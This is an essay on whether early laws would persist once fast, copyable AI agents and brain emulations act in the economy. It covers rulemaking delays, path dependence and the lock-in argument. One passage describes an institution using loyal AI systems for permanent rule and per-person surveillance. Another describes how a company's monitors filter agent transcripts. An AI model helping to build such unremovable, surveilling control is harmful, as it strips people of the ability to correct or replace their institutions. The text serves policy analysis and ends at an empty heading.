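# Would early laws and institutions persist in a world of fast, copyable digital actors?

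## Law for actors that are fast and can be copied

People make law only as fast as they can read, argue and vote. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have begun to ask what would happen to law if many of the actors it bound were software, whether AI agents or computer models of particular human brains. Such actors could think far faster than any person, and their owners could copy them like files. Would the laws and institutions in force when they arrived persist, and would legal change slow down or speed up?

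Suppose a bill takes two years to pass through a legislature. A haulage firm that will have to comply with it might buy a few lorries and replace some drivers in that time, so its managers can wait for the vote and then adapt. A software system that thinks 1,000 times as fast as they do could do 2,000 years' worth of human thinking in the same period. It could have started and abandoned several lines of business long before the vote, and a bill that fitted the first may fit none of the others.

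A *fast digital actor* is a software system that makes decisions and acts in the world faster than a human can. Its *speed factor* is how many times faster than a human it thinks, 1,000 in this case. *Calendar time* is time by the clock, and *subjective time* is time as the fast actor experiences it: calendar time multiplied by the speed factor. Nobody knows whether AI agents experience anything. For an agent that doesn't, subjective time can stand for the amount of thinking that fits into a stretch of calendar time. The calculated subjective time is a maximum, since an actor with nothing to do until the vote could pause or run slowly and skip most of the 2,000 years.

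In law, an *institution* is a lasting arrangement of offices and procedures, such as a court, a parliament or a patent office. A *legal rule* is a requirement, prohibition or permission that such institutions enforce. Legislatures enact *statutes*, which stay the same until the legislature changes them. Judges build up *common law* case by case as people bring disputes, and each decision guides later ones. Rules and institutions can last for different lengths of time. For example, a parliament that is centuries old may replace most of its statutes within a few decades.

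### Emulations and AI agents

Much of the thinking about societies of fast digital actors starts from emulations. An *emulation*, or *em*, is a computer model of a particular human brain that thinks as that person would. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) assumed that engineers would learn to make ems cheaply, and used standard economics, physics and social science to work out what would follow. Copying an em onto spare hardware creates another with the same memories and habits, and the two then diverge. An employer could train one em for a job and copy it a million times. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, Hanson said he expected most ems to be copies of the best few hundred humans, and most of those copies to last only a few hours before they end or retire.

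Hanson's typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed. He expects the cost of running an em to rise in proportion to its speed over a very wide range, which implies that an hour's worth of em thought costs about the same whether the em takes an hour to do it or four seconds. The economy in his scenario doubles in less than a month, and the whole era lasts a year or two. If a bill took two years to pass and was introduced on the era's first day, it would become law at about the time the era ended.

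Hanson's em economy grows quickly mainly because factories can make workers as fast as they make other capital, but also because competition is stronger and computers matter more. He holds that fast thinking by itself should not add much to growth. He estimates the economy's doubling time from how long present-day factories need to produce their own mass, and from the historical trend in growth rates across the foraging, farming and industrial eras. So the speed of ems and the growth rate are separate parameters, and his estimate of one could be wrong even if the other is right.

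All of these figures are assumptions of Hanson's scenario. He chose them either because they seemed most likely or because they were simple enough to reason with. Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that Hanson puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand. Two other assumptions matter especially for law. The scenario mostly assumes competitive markets with low regulation, so it isn't evidence that regulation would be light. It also assumes that ems arrive while other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability, which now looks doubtful because companies already run AI agents in large numbers and nobody has emulated a human brain.

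AI agents run on trained models rather than brain scans, and no single speed factor describes them. In one case from May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner used agents to port Bun, a tool for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that porting the 535,496 lines took 11 days with about 50 automated workflows, and estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year. That is a factor of about 33 in calendar time.

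Much of the gain came from running many agents at once rather than from the speed of any one agent. At one stage Sumner had 64 instances of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writing code in parallel while other instances reviewed every line. He spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and correcting them. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the year of human work is his own guess. But he isn't the only source of evidence for the port. Willison (2026), a software blogger, found the names of 563 Rust source files in the copy of Anthropic's coding tool on his own computer and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices. The task suited agents unusually well because Bun came with about a million automated checks that showed where the new code failed, and legislatures have nothing comparable for testing a bill.

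In September 2026, Anthropic published its own count of the AI agents working on its research and engineering at any one time in August. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the figure as about 30,000 on the company's most-used internal platform, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives it as "over 30,000". Adding another agent takes hardware and electricity, while a new human engineer needs some twenty years of upbringing and schooling.

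Human attention does not multiply in the same way. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The company has adjusted its monitoring to this. According to Mint, software checks every agent action before it takes effect, a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Courts and legislatures also depend on people reading things. Although one company's internal controls are not law, the ratio of 50 to 100,000 gives a sense of the workload they would face if they had to supervise such actors with human staff only.

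### Three meanings of slower legal change

The claim that legal change would slow can mean fewer changes per calendar year, per subjective year, or per doubling of the economy. Writers on the subject do not always say which they mean, and whether the claim is true can depend on the measure.

If a country makes *r* changes to its law in a calendar year, an actor with speed factor *s* sees *r*/*s* of them in each subjective year. If the economy takes *T* calendar years to double, *r* × *T* changes fall within one doubling. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson said that an em economy would double roughly every month, while the present one doubles every 15 years. Suppose a country now makes ten significant changes a year to its commercial law. The table applies the two formulas to that invented figure and to Hanson's numbers, first with legal change ten times as frequent as today and then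 360 times as frequent.

| | Per calendar year | Per subjective year | Per doubling of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 10 | 150 |
| Em era, law changes 10 times as often | 100 | 0.1 | about 8 |
| Em era, law changes 360 times as often | 3,600 | 3.6 | 300 |

In the last row, legal change is far faster per calendar year and has doubled relative to economic growth. Yet a typical em sees barely a third as many changes in a subjective year as a person sees in a year now, so the law could reasonably seem almost static to it. With the smaller increase in the middle row, a human lawyer would still find the pace of reform exhausting, but an em would wait ten subjective years for each change, and legal change would lag far behind economic growth.

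By the same arithmetic, legal change would have to become 180 times as frequent by the calendar to keep its present pace per economic doubling, and 1,000 times as frequent to keep its present pace per subjective year. The second number is larger because the economy would change more slowly relative to the typical em's experience than it does relative to ours. A month at 1,000 times human speed is about 83 subjective years, so a kilo-em would live through one doubling of the economy in roughly a human lifetime, whereas a person today lives through about five.

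Each measure suits a different question. Calendar years matter for the humans who remain and for any institution that runs on elections and terms of office. Changes per doubling are a better guide to whether rules still fit the activity they govern, although old rules may still fit well if the economy doubles by making more of the same. Subjective years affect whether an actor can treat a rule as fixed when it plans. Hanson's ems run at many speeds, so the subjective pace of law would be different at each speed. A statute that is a week old to a human would be about 19 years old to a kilo-em.

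### Path dependence, lock-in and entrenchment

The test of persistence is whether a different early choice would have led to a different outcome. A low rate of change does not show that early choices bind anyone, since rules may last because people are content with them.

An outcome shows *path dependence* when it depends on which earlier choice was made, even after the reasons for that choice have gone. Countries that drive on the left mostly do so because they started that way, and their road signs and cars are now built for it. Sweden nevertheless changed sides in 1967, so a government can overcome even strong path dependence if it is willing to pay for the change. *Entrenchment* makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary law. Drafters can write it into the rule itself, as when a constitution requires a two-thirds majority for amendments. It can also happen without anyone planning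 it, because people gain an interest in keeping the rule. Once families have bought houses in reliance on a tax relief, for example, its repeal has organised opponents.

*Lock-in* is the strongest of these ideas and the hardest to define. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) uses a definition in which a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still cannot foresee things like the weather. Human extinction counts as lock-in. The paper also allows for partial stability, where an institution's values may be safe against everything except the decisions of a few particular people.

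The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition he knows but still finds the term "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a state that nobody can leave, though in some of the cases that worry him most, those in power could change course at any time and never will. Defining lock-in as a state that persists does not work well either, because a society might settle into a cycle of boom and bust without staying in one state for long, or a single event might decide a great deal while leaving nothing fixed. MacAskill gives the example of whether the United States or China becomes dominant after the arrival of superintelligence, which could matter for the rest of history even if the system of government changed dramatically afterwards in either case. There is also no sharp line at which uncertainty stops being "notable". He concludes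 that lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path dependence, and prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that might easily not have happened and that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's whole span.

His preference is useful to lawyers because a legal text and its effects can last for different lengths of time. An early statute might allow only existing companies to own fast digital actors. Ten years later the legislature might repeal it, but by then those companies could hold most of the country's wealth and dictate what replaces it. Someone who looked only at the statute book would conclude that the rule had not persisted, and would miss its lasting effects.

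*AGI and Lock-in* is about institutions that might last millions of years or more. A rule that lasted 20 calendar years would be unremarkable by that standard, or by the standard of most legal history, but at a speed factor of 1,000 it would have lasted 20,000 subjective years.

There are four views of what would happen. The first is that law would fall behind, because legislatures, courts and agencies would still work at roughly human speed while the conduct they govern became faster. The second is that early rules would become permanent, because AI systems could preserve and enforce them without the deaths, forgetting and changes of mind that have undone past regimes. The third, contrary to both, is that legal change would speed up, because fast digital actors could draft, argue and decide cases as well as bring them. The fourth is that the fate of early rules would depend on whether their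 authors made them general, detailed or temporary.

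## The view that law would fall behind

A rule stays in force until an institution with the authority to do so changes it. If that institution works at human speed, the rule will last at least as long as replacing it takes, however badly it fits by then. On this view, early rules survive even if nobody defends them, because the people who could replace them are slow. The same slowness leaves new kinds of conduct with no rule at all.

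### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

In *Social Change* (1922), the sociologist William Ogburn argued that the parts of a culture change at different rates, with inventions usually changing first and customs and laws adjusting later. He called the delay *cultural lag*. His main example was the decades between the spread of dangerous factory machinery in the United States and the first laws to compensate injured workers.

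In Ogburn's example the law eventually caught up. The business writer Larry Downes was less hopeful in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009). His central claim was that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". If that is right, the gap between technology and law grows every year. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, quotes the claim in a 2018 essay for the blog Technology Liberation Front. He points to the price of sequencing a human genome, which fell from over $100 million to under $1,000 in two decades. His weaker example is the US government's attempt to break up Microsoft in the late 1990s. He thinks rival browsers such as Firefox and Chrome made it pointless, but the two sides settled in 2001, before either browser came out.

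Downes's claim compares measured quantities, such as the price of computing, with legal change, which nobody has measured on the same scale. A huge fall in the price of sequencing a genome doesn't require an equally huge number of new laws. But the argument about fast digital actors doesn't depend on exponential growth, because a constant difference in speed between the actors and their lawmakers is enough to produce a long wait for legal change.

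Legal scholars now call the mismatch the *pacing problem*, a term that the law professor Gary Marchant did much to popularize. Kaal, in *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law's Diminishing Capacity*, writes that innovation is speeding up while agencies are taking longer to make rules. He blames the delays on agencies' growing legal and evidentiary burdens, partisan gridlock, and legislators' habit of waiting for a crisis. As a result, he says, a new product often changes so much while an agency is writing a rule about it that the finished rule is obsolete.

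*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents. When an agent exceeds its authority, or agents from several companies break the law together, courts are slow to work out who is responsible and do so after the event. One example is California's lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents. The state filed it on 16 November 2026, about four months after the July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and filing only starts a case. Blycha and colleagues are proposing their own registration system for agents, so they have a reason to stress how far the law lags behind.

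### How long a statute or a rule takes

A US statute begins as a bill. A committee may hold hearings on it and amend it. The House and the Senate must then pass the same text, and the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. A bill that has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress lapses, and its sponsors must start again.

Congress can move quickly when its leaders agree. The USA PATRIOT Act, which widened surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, became law three days after it was introduced, although negotiators had spent weeks on earlier versions. A digital actor running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those three days as about eight years. When leaders disagree, faster drafting does little to help, and a bill may have to wait for the next election, which can be two years away.

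Agencies write most of the detail of American law. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) cites an estimate that they produce more than 90% of American laws. An agency researches a problem and drafts a rule. If the rule is significant, the agency also estimates its costs and benefits and sends the draft to the White House for review. The agency then publishes a notice of the proposal, invites public comments, responds to them, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. Anyone the rule harms can sue, and a court will set aside a rule it finds "arbitrary and capricious".

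Estimates of how long it takes to make a federal rule depend heavily on which step counts as the start. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found that 16 rules from four agencies took about four years on average from start to finish, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. GAO warned that the 16 rules did not represent all rules, and it used case studies because agencies kept so few records of the time they spent.

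Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) covers more rules but gives a shorter average. The group, which campaigns for stronger regulation, analysed over 20 years of the government's regulatory agenda. It found that "economically significant" rules, those with the largest effects on the economy, took 2.4 years on average, and that those finished in 2016 took 3.8. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) explains that the study counts from when a rule first appears on the agenda, and adds that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed almost four years for an economically significant rule. Medical Xpress (2014) reports a median of 7.3 years, including the work before the proposal, for the Food and Drug Administration's most important rules between 2000 and 2012.

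Software could shorten some of these steps a great deal and others hardly at all.

| Step | What software could speed up | What would still take calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Research and drafting | Literature searches, cost estimates, successive drafts | New experiments, field data, officials' decisions |
| White House review | Checks on the analysis | Bargaining between officials, normally up to 90 days |
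| Public comment | Sorting and summarising comments | The comment period, normally 60 days for a significant rule |
| Final rule | Replies to comments, the statement of reasons | Approval by an official, then 60 days before a major rule takes effect |
| Court challenge | Legal research and written arguments | Hearings, deliberation, appeals |

The two 60-day periods are deliberate. The comment period gives people time to learn about a proposal and object to it, and the delay at the end gives them time to prepare and Congress time to step in. Together they last 120 days, about 8% of a four-year rulemaking. Even if every other step were instant, an actor with a speed factor of 1,000 would still wait about 330 subjective years for a new rule.

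Comment periods may also delay rules by more than the days they last. A study of more than 360 major rules, published in The Regulatory Review, found that rules with longer comment periods generally took longer to finish. That does not show that the extra days caused the delay, since agencies are likely to allow more time for complicated or unpopular rules.

These waiting periods can be shortened. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2012) notes that agencies can already skip the proposal stage under certain exceptions to move faster. Congress could widen those exceptions, but opponents of a rule would then lose the chance to object before it took effect.

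### Ossification

Procedure can also slow rulemaking unintentionally. *Ossification* is the build-up of procedures and legal risks that makes agencies slow or unwilling to revise their rules. Yackee and Yackee credit the law professor Donald Elliott with coining the term in 1990, but another law professor, Thomas McGarity, made it famous. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), McGarity argued that extra procedures, required analyses and outside reviews burdened rulemaking so much that its advantage over deciding case by case was no longer obvious. He also saw signs that agencies were trying to avoid rulemaking.

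Courts did much of this. The statute that governs rulemaking requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce, 2012) describes how judges came to take a "hard look" at rules and to expect encyclopedic explanations. Judges also reject a proposal that does not foreshadow the final rule or that leaves out a study the agency later relies on. An agency must therefore nearly finish a rule before proposing it, and the proposal for a major rule can run to hundreds of pages. Presidents and Congress added their own requirements, including reviews of a rule's paperwork and its effect on small firms. Officials told GAO that these reviews took more of their resources than newer requirements did.

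All this protects old rules as well as hindering new ones. In its best-known "hard look" decision, in 1983, the Supreme Court ruled against an agency that had repealed a car-safety rule without adequately explaining why. An agency must therefore build much the same record to repeal an outdated rule as to adopt a new one.

Researchers disagree about whether ossification is widespread. Yackee and Yackee tested the idea on the US Department of the Interior, whose agencies regulate areas including endangered species, mining and grazing on public land. They matched 2,718 final rules to their proposals and compared those from 1950 to 1975 with those from 1976 to 1990, after ossification was supposed to have set in. The department finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days of proposing them in the earlier period, but only about 40% in the later one. The time needed to finish 90% of rules rose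 from roughly one year to roughly two.

Their other results point the other way. The department produced over 50% more rules a year in the later period, and the share of proposals that became final barely changed, from 89% to 88%. Only 17 rules took five years or more. Officials may have used the extra time to explain their decisions more fully, since the average National Park Service proposal grew from 1,161 words to 3,206. Yackee and Yackee conclude that the evidence for a serious or widespread problem is mixed and relatively weak. Jordan (2000) had similarly found that court review might hinder agencies less than critics claimed.

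Pierce replied that they had tested the wrong claim. He argued that ossification affects only controversial, high-stakes rules, which are roughly the hundred or so economically significant rules a year. Counting from the proposal also leaves out most of the work. He cited a study of 90 EPA rulemakings by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, which found that the agency spent an average of four years on a rule before proposing it and 1.5 years afterwards. On that basis, he suggested that most of the Interior Department's rules actually took six to eight years.

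The suggestion is hard to accept as it stands, because it applies a ratio from EPA rules on toxic air pollution to rules on things like grazing permits. The suggested time is also far above the average of 2.4 years that Public Citizen later found for economically significant rules, although that average may leave out a lot of work that agencies do before they list a rule on the agenda. Pierce says that he is not neutral, and that nobody had yet systematically studied the rules he considers most important.

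The evidence best supports a narrow version of the claim, in which ordinary rules still pass but contested ones take years. A rule about who may own fast digital actors, or how many copies a company may run, would surely be contested.

Agencies that find formal rules too slow can use "soft law", meaning guidance, industry standards and similar arrangements without the full force of a rule. Thierer and two co-authors argue that soft law is already the main way the United States governs new technology. Officials can change guidance quickly, so the formal rule may stay on the books for decades while practice moves away from it. An early text could therefore persist without having much effect.

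### What happens if only part of the process speeds up

Lawmakers would presumably use fast software too. Suppose that making a law takes a time *T* today, and that software speeds up a share *f* of the work by the same factor *s* at which the regulated actors think. The law then takes *T*[(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*] in calendar time. This has the same form as Amdahl's law, which describes how the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits the speed of the whole. Multiplying by *s* gives the subjective time for the regulated actors, *T*[(1 − *f*)*s* + *f*].

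The table applies these formulas to a process that takes 24 months today. The shares are assumptions, since nobody has measured how much of the law-making process software could speed up. A share of 0.9 is generous for a major rule, because the two 60-day waits alone take up about 8% of a four-year process, not counting the time officials and judges need to deliberate.

| Speed factor | Calendar time, *f* = 0.9 | Subjective time, *f* = 0.9 | Calendar time, *f* = 0.99 | Subjective time, *f* = 0.99 |
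|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 2 years | 24 months | 2 years |
| 10 | 4.6 months | 3.8 years | 2.6 months | 2.2 years |
| 100 | 2.6 months | 22 years | 15 days | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 2.4 months | 202 years | 8 days | 22 years |

With a share of 0.9 and a speed factor of 1,000, a law takes a tenth of the time it takes now, yet the actors it governs would wait 202 subjective years for it. Law can therefore take less calendar time and still fall further behind. Most of the calendar time is saved at low speed factors. Going from a factor of 10 to one of 1,000 saves only another 2.2 months, because nearly all the remaining time is then spent on steps that software cannot shorten.

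The subjective wait stays at two years only if *f* is exactly 1, meaning no step runs at human speed. At a speed factor of 1,000, even limiting the wait to ten subjective years would require the human-speed steps to take less than three days in total. An election campaign or a jury trial can easily last longer.

Law also falls behind when measured against economic growth. Today's economy grows by about a tenth during the two years a bill takes to pass, but Hanson's em economy, doubling every month, would grow more than fivefold during the 2.4 months.

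The formula assumes that the human steps take no longer than they do now, which may be too optimistic. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, point out that opponents in a legal dispute tend to use new tools against each other. Digital documents were easier to search, but lawyers demanded and handed over far more of them, and litigation stayed expensive. Cheap AI could similarly leave judges with far more claims to decide. Curl and colleagues cite the law professor Yonathan Arbel, who predicts two to five times as much litigation, an estimate they call very rough but conservative. If the human-speed steps in the example also took two to five times as long, the 2.4 months would become about five months to a year, or roughly 400 to 1,000 subjective years. That wait matters only if the actors are doing something new in the meantime.

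### What could slow the actors down

Law has less catching up to do if society's ability to adapt also limits how fast new technology spreads. An essay on Technology Liberation Front responding to Downes and Thierer makes this argument, and quotes Hanson's view that this ability is the main limit. For example, a hospital whose nurses need six months to learn each new record system cannot adopt five a year.

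This reply is good where people have to learn to use the technology, but weaker where they don't. Sumner's agents completed a port of Bun in 11 days, and it reached users of Anthropic's coding tool in an ordinary update that required them to learn nothing. In an em economy, most buyers, sellers and workers would be ems, so most of society would adapt at em speed while a human legislature still adapted at human speed.

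The same essay suggests that delaying regulation can be sensible. Rules are hard to reverse and their benefits are uncertain, so a government may do better to wait and learn more, as a company might delay building a factory until it knows whether customers will come. With fast digital actors, each month of waiting would reveal more about what they do, but it would also leave time for more harm. The argument justifies waiting only while the government could still act quickly once it had learned enough, and the pacing problem calls that ability into question.

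Existing law may limit digital actors to human speed. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026) lists the ways in which American law reserves roles for people. About a fifth of jobs require a formal certification. Freight trains must have a crew of two, a doctor must make the final diagnosis even when an AI system has summarised the evidence, and company officers must certify regulatory filings. In the past year, seven states have passed laws that require human involvement in decisions about insurance coverage or reimbursement.

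Curl and colleagues find the same thing in legal services, where most states restrict who may give legal advice and who may own a law firm. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to help people fill in a New York form for answering debt-collection lawsuits. It won a court order protecting the scheme, but an appeals court overturned the order. An AI system that gave the same help could be challenged on the same grounds. Even if states dropped these restrictions, judges would still need time to decide cases and clients would need time to understand what they were signing. Curl and colleagues think people should keep those roles, and they say this is a value judgement.

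If a human must approve every diagnosis or court filing, agents in those fields can act only as fast as the human approves, and law at human speed can keep up with little trouble. But these approval requirements are early rules, written before fast digital actors existed, so if they hold, early rules have persisted. They also leave large areas uncovered, since nobody needs a licence to write software, and two companies' agents can negotiate a contract without a lawyer on either side.

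Governments can also remove the barriers. Arizona lifted its restrictions on who may own a law firm, and the number of companies it authorised grew from 19 to 136 between 2022 and 2025. Utah tried a similar reform but then tightened its requirements, and its number of authorised companies fell from 39 to 11. Other companies act without permission. Curl and colleagues recount that Uber and Airbnb paid their fines and grew so quickly that lawmakers had little choice but to legalise what they were doing. A company whose workforce can multiply in a day could use the same tactic much faster. It could also move to a country with more favourable rules, as Thierer says of entrepreneurs in general.

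Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and technology, objects to the phrase "law lag". She argues that it presents technology as advancing by its own momentum, leaving lawmakers only to catch up. But law helps shape technology from the start, for example by settling what an inventor can patent and who pays when a product injures someone. The Technology Liberation Front essay makes a similar point with the iPhone, which Apple designed for particular commercial ends and which spread because people wanted it.

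Her objection fits fast digital actors well in one respect. Before the first of them starts work, there will already be law on who owns the hardware it runs on and who must honour the contracts it makes, and its developers will design it with those rules in mind. Early law would then have more influence than the view that law would fall behind suggests. But developers who have built their products around a rule have a reason to oppose changing it, so a legislature would have to overcome their opposition as well as its own slowness.

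## The view that early rules would become permanent

Slow lawmaking can keep a bad rule in force, but many rules survive even when lawmakers have enough time to replace them, because people who have arranged their affairs around a rule fight to keep it. On the view that early rules would become permanent, AI systems could make this resistance much stronger by storing, interpreting and enforcing a rule exactly as lawmakers meant it. How much that would add depends on how persistent rules already are.

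### Why rules persist without AI

The width of railway track, or gauge, is a standard example of path dependence. Trains can run straight from one line to another only if both use the same gauge, so new railways have nearly always copied the lines they joined, even when engineers preferred a different width. The economist Paul David listed three conditions for this result, which are cited in EH.net's encyclopedia entry on *path dependence*. The parts of the system must fit together, a technique must become more useful as more people adopt it (*increasing returns*), and the investment must be hard to undo.

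Laws often meet these conditions. Loans, leases and insurance policies all have to fit a country's rule about what makes a contract binding. Each new agreement gives lawyers more standard wording to reuse, and nobody can easily rewrite ten thousand signed contracts.

In *Path Dependence in the Law*, the law professor Oona Hathaway combines increasing returns with ideas from two other fields. One, from evolutionary biology, is that long periods of stability end in short bursts of change. The other, from rational choice theory, is that the order in which people consider their options can decide which one they pick. In a common-law system, the order in which cases reach the courts can therefore shape the law.

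American baseball's antitrust exemption is an example of an early rule that persisted. In 1922 the Supreme Court ruled that professional baseball was not interstate commerce, so federal antitrust law, which forbids businesses to restrain competition, did not apply to it. By 1953 the Court read "interstate commerce" far more broadly, but it refused when a player named George Toolson asked it to reconsider the exemption. It reasoned that the clubs had built up their business for thirty years on the understanding that they were exempt, and that Congress could change the law if it wished.

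The Court then refused the same exemption to boxing promoters and a football league. In the 1957 football case, it admitted that it would have ruled against baseball too if the question had been new. Another player, Curt Flood, lost in 1972, although the majority called the exemption an anomaly. Between Toolson's case and Flood's, members of Congress introduced more than 50 bills on baseball and antitrust, but only a few passed even one chamber. Congress let major-league players sue under antitrust law in 1998, 76 years after the first ruling, but left much of the rest of the exemption in place.

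This meets the test for path dependence, because the Court itself said that a different order of cases would have produced a different rule. The rule lasted because the clubs had invested in reliance on it and lobbied to keep it, the judges followed precedent, and repeal needed the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president.

The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that increasing returns are especially strong in politics. A law binds everyone, so a person who dislikes it can't switch to another the way a customer can switch products, and one voter gains little by acting alone to change it. People who hold power under existing rules can use it to write further rules in their own favour. People also find it hard to tell which policy caused a bad result, so mistakes can go uncorrected for a long time.

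George Tsebelis, another political scientist, studied what he called *veto players*, the people and bodies that must agree to a change in the law. As their number grows and their preferences move apart, there are fewer changes that all of them prefer to the existing law. If each of three bodies independently accepted half of all proposals, one proposal in eight would pass, and with five bodies, one in 32 would. Real legislatures don't decide independently, but adding bodies still tends to reduce the number of proposals that pass.

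Precedent can hide the need for change as well as prevent it, according to *The Path Dependence of the Law*, because a judge who sees nothing new in a case has little reason to explain or re-examine the old rule. How strongly precedent binds judges depends on the legal system. Todd Zywicki's *The Rise and Fall of Efficiency in the Common Law* describes an older common law in which precedents were weak and several courts competed, so a bad ruling was less likely to spread.

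In *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, Bell holds that how far a rule can change depends on how many other parts of the law rely on it, and he stresses that law does sometimes break with its past. The baseball exemption lasted for generations but eventually lost its most important part. Ordinary causes of change include judges retiring, owners selling up and opponents eventually organising. The argument about AI is that an institution could remove these causes.

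### How AI systems could preserve a rule

*AGI and Lock-in* assumes *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It first argues that a written rule records only a small part of what its writers wanted. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a moral problem that a new technology has created. But an institution could store a whole mind, either an em (a brain emulation) of someone who wrote its rules or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the people who wrote them.

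Computers can keep such a record almost perfectly. One simple method is to store several copies of each bit (a 0 or 1) and, once a day, reset them all to the value most of them hold. An error then persists only if most copies of the same bit change on the same day. In the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much extra storage a petabyte of data, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, would need to last a billion years.

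Finnveden's answer used a failure rate of *p* = 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day for ordinary computer memory. Suppose the system keeps an odd number *N* of copies of each bit, so that *k* = (*N* + 1)/2 copies make a majority. The chance of losing a given bit on a given day is then about C(*N*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ, where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of *N*. Multiplying this by 365 billion days gives the expected number of errors per bit, and multiplying that by the number of bits gives the expected total number of errors.

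| Copies of each bit | Expected errors per bit in a billion years | Expected errors in a petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 million |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0001 |

Five copies are enough to handle random faults. Finnveden multiplied this by five separate sites to allow for earthquakes and human mistakes, making 25 copies. The calculation assumes that somebody keeps the power on and replaces worn-out hardware. Trammell wondered whether an institution that used 24/25 of its storage for backups would lose out to rivals. Finnveden replied that it would need this much protection only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers.

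Legal texts are tiny by comparison. The US Constitution, with its amendments, has about 45,000 characters. By the same formula, storing three copies of each bit would preserve it for a billion years, with odds of about 10,000 to 1 in favor. Paper and ink have been enough to preserve the original wording since 1787, but judges have changed their interpretation of it many times.

Suppose a country's first law on digital actors allows only a "natural person" to own one, and thirty years later an em claims to be a natural person. Today, new judges would decide. In the scheme that *AGI and Lock-in* describes, the institution would instead start up a copy of the system that interprets the law, as it was when the law passed, tell it what had happened since, and ask for a ruling.

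That copy can't have changed its mind over the thirty years, because it hasn't been running. But it still has to learn what an em is, and the briefing might sway it. The institution could therefore start many copies, give each the facts and arguments in a different order, and let them compare their conclusions. If the ruling depended on the order, the institution could settle for a safe but second-best decision.

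Systems that enforce the law every day would have to keep learning. The institution could reset them often to a tested version. Where a job needed longer experience, other systems with less exposure to new information could supervise the work and stop anything disastrous. Several systems could also do the same job and decide by majority vote, which would remove random changes in their goals just as it removes random errors in data.

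The next danger to the institution is rebellion. Past rulers depended on soldiers, police and officials who could change sides. If AI systems loyal to the institution did all these jobs, there would be no insiders to carry out a coup, and a general strike would not stop the government from working. The rest of the population could still attack, but the institution could build enough loyal systems to outnumber and watch them.

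At the extreme, an institution could assign one AI system to watch each person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that renting hardware roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Running it continuously for a year would have cost $87,600, more than six times the world's output per person. They add that the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so a decade of similar declines would bring the yearly cost down to between $15,000 and $300. They also think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

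Digital actors would be harder to watch than people. A supervisor working at human speed could not follow an actor running 1,000 times faster, and if a company made a million copies of an agent overnight, the institution would have a million more agents to watch. Its own systems would have to run as fast and multiply as quickly. *AGI and Lock-in* partly addresses this problem by suggesting that the institution might need to keep the most advanced AI for itself and ban anything better.

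The last step is to prevent outside interference. The paper assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic power over the whole world, so only an alien civilisation could overthrow it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the arguments about storage and outside disruption are solid. They are less certain that people could give AI systems the right goals and keep those goals stable. They are most confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology if it had to. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

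The paper claims only that people could build these things, not that they would. It mentions that perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goal they could never change. It also accepts that most people might reach similar views about what is good if they thought for long enough, in which case early choices would matter less.

A law for fast digital actors would need to last only two calendar years, rather than a million, to cover the whole of Hanson's em era. Many of the paper's techniques, such as backups against asteroid strikes, would then be unnecessary, but keeping goals stable would still be a problem.

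### Constitutions and treaties that AI systems enforce

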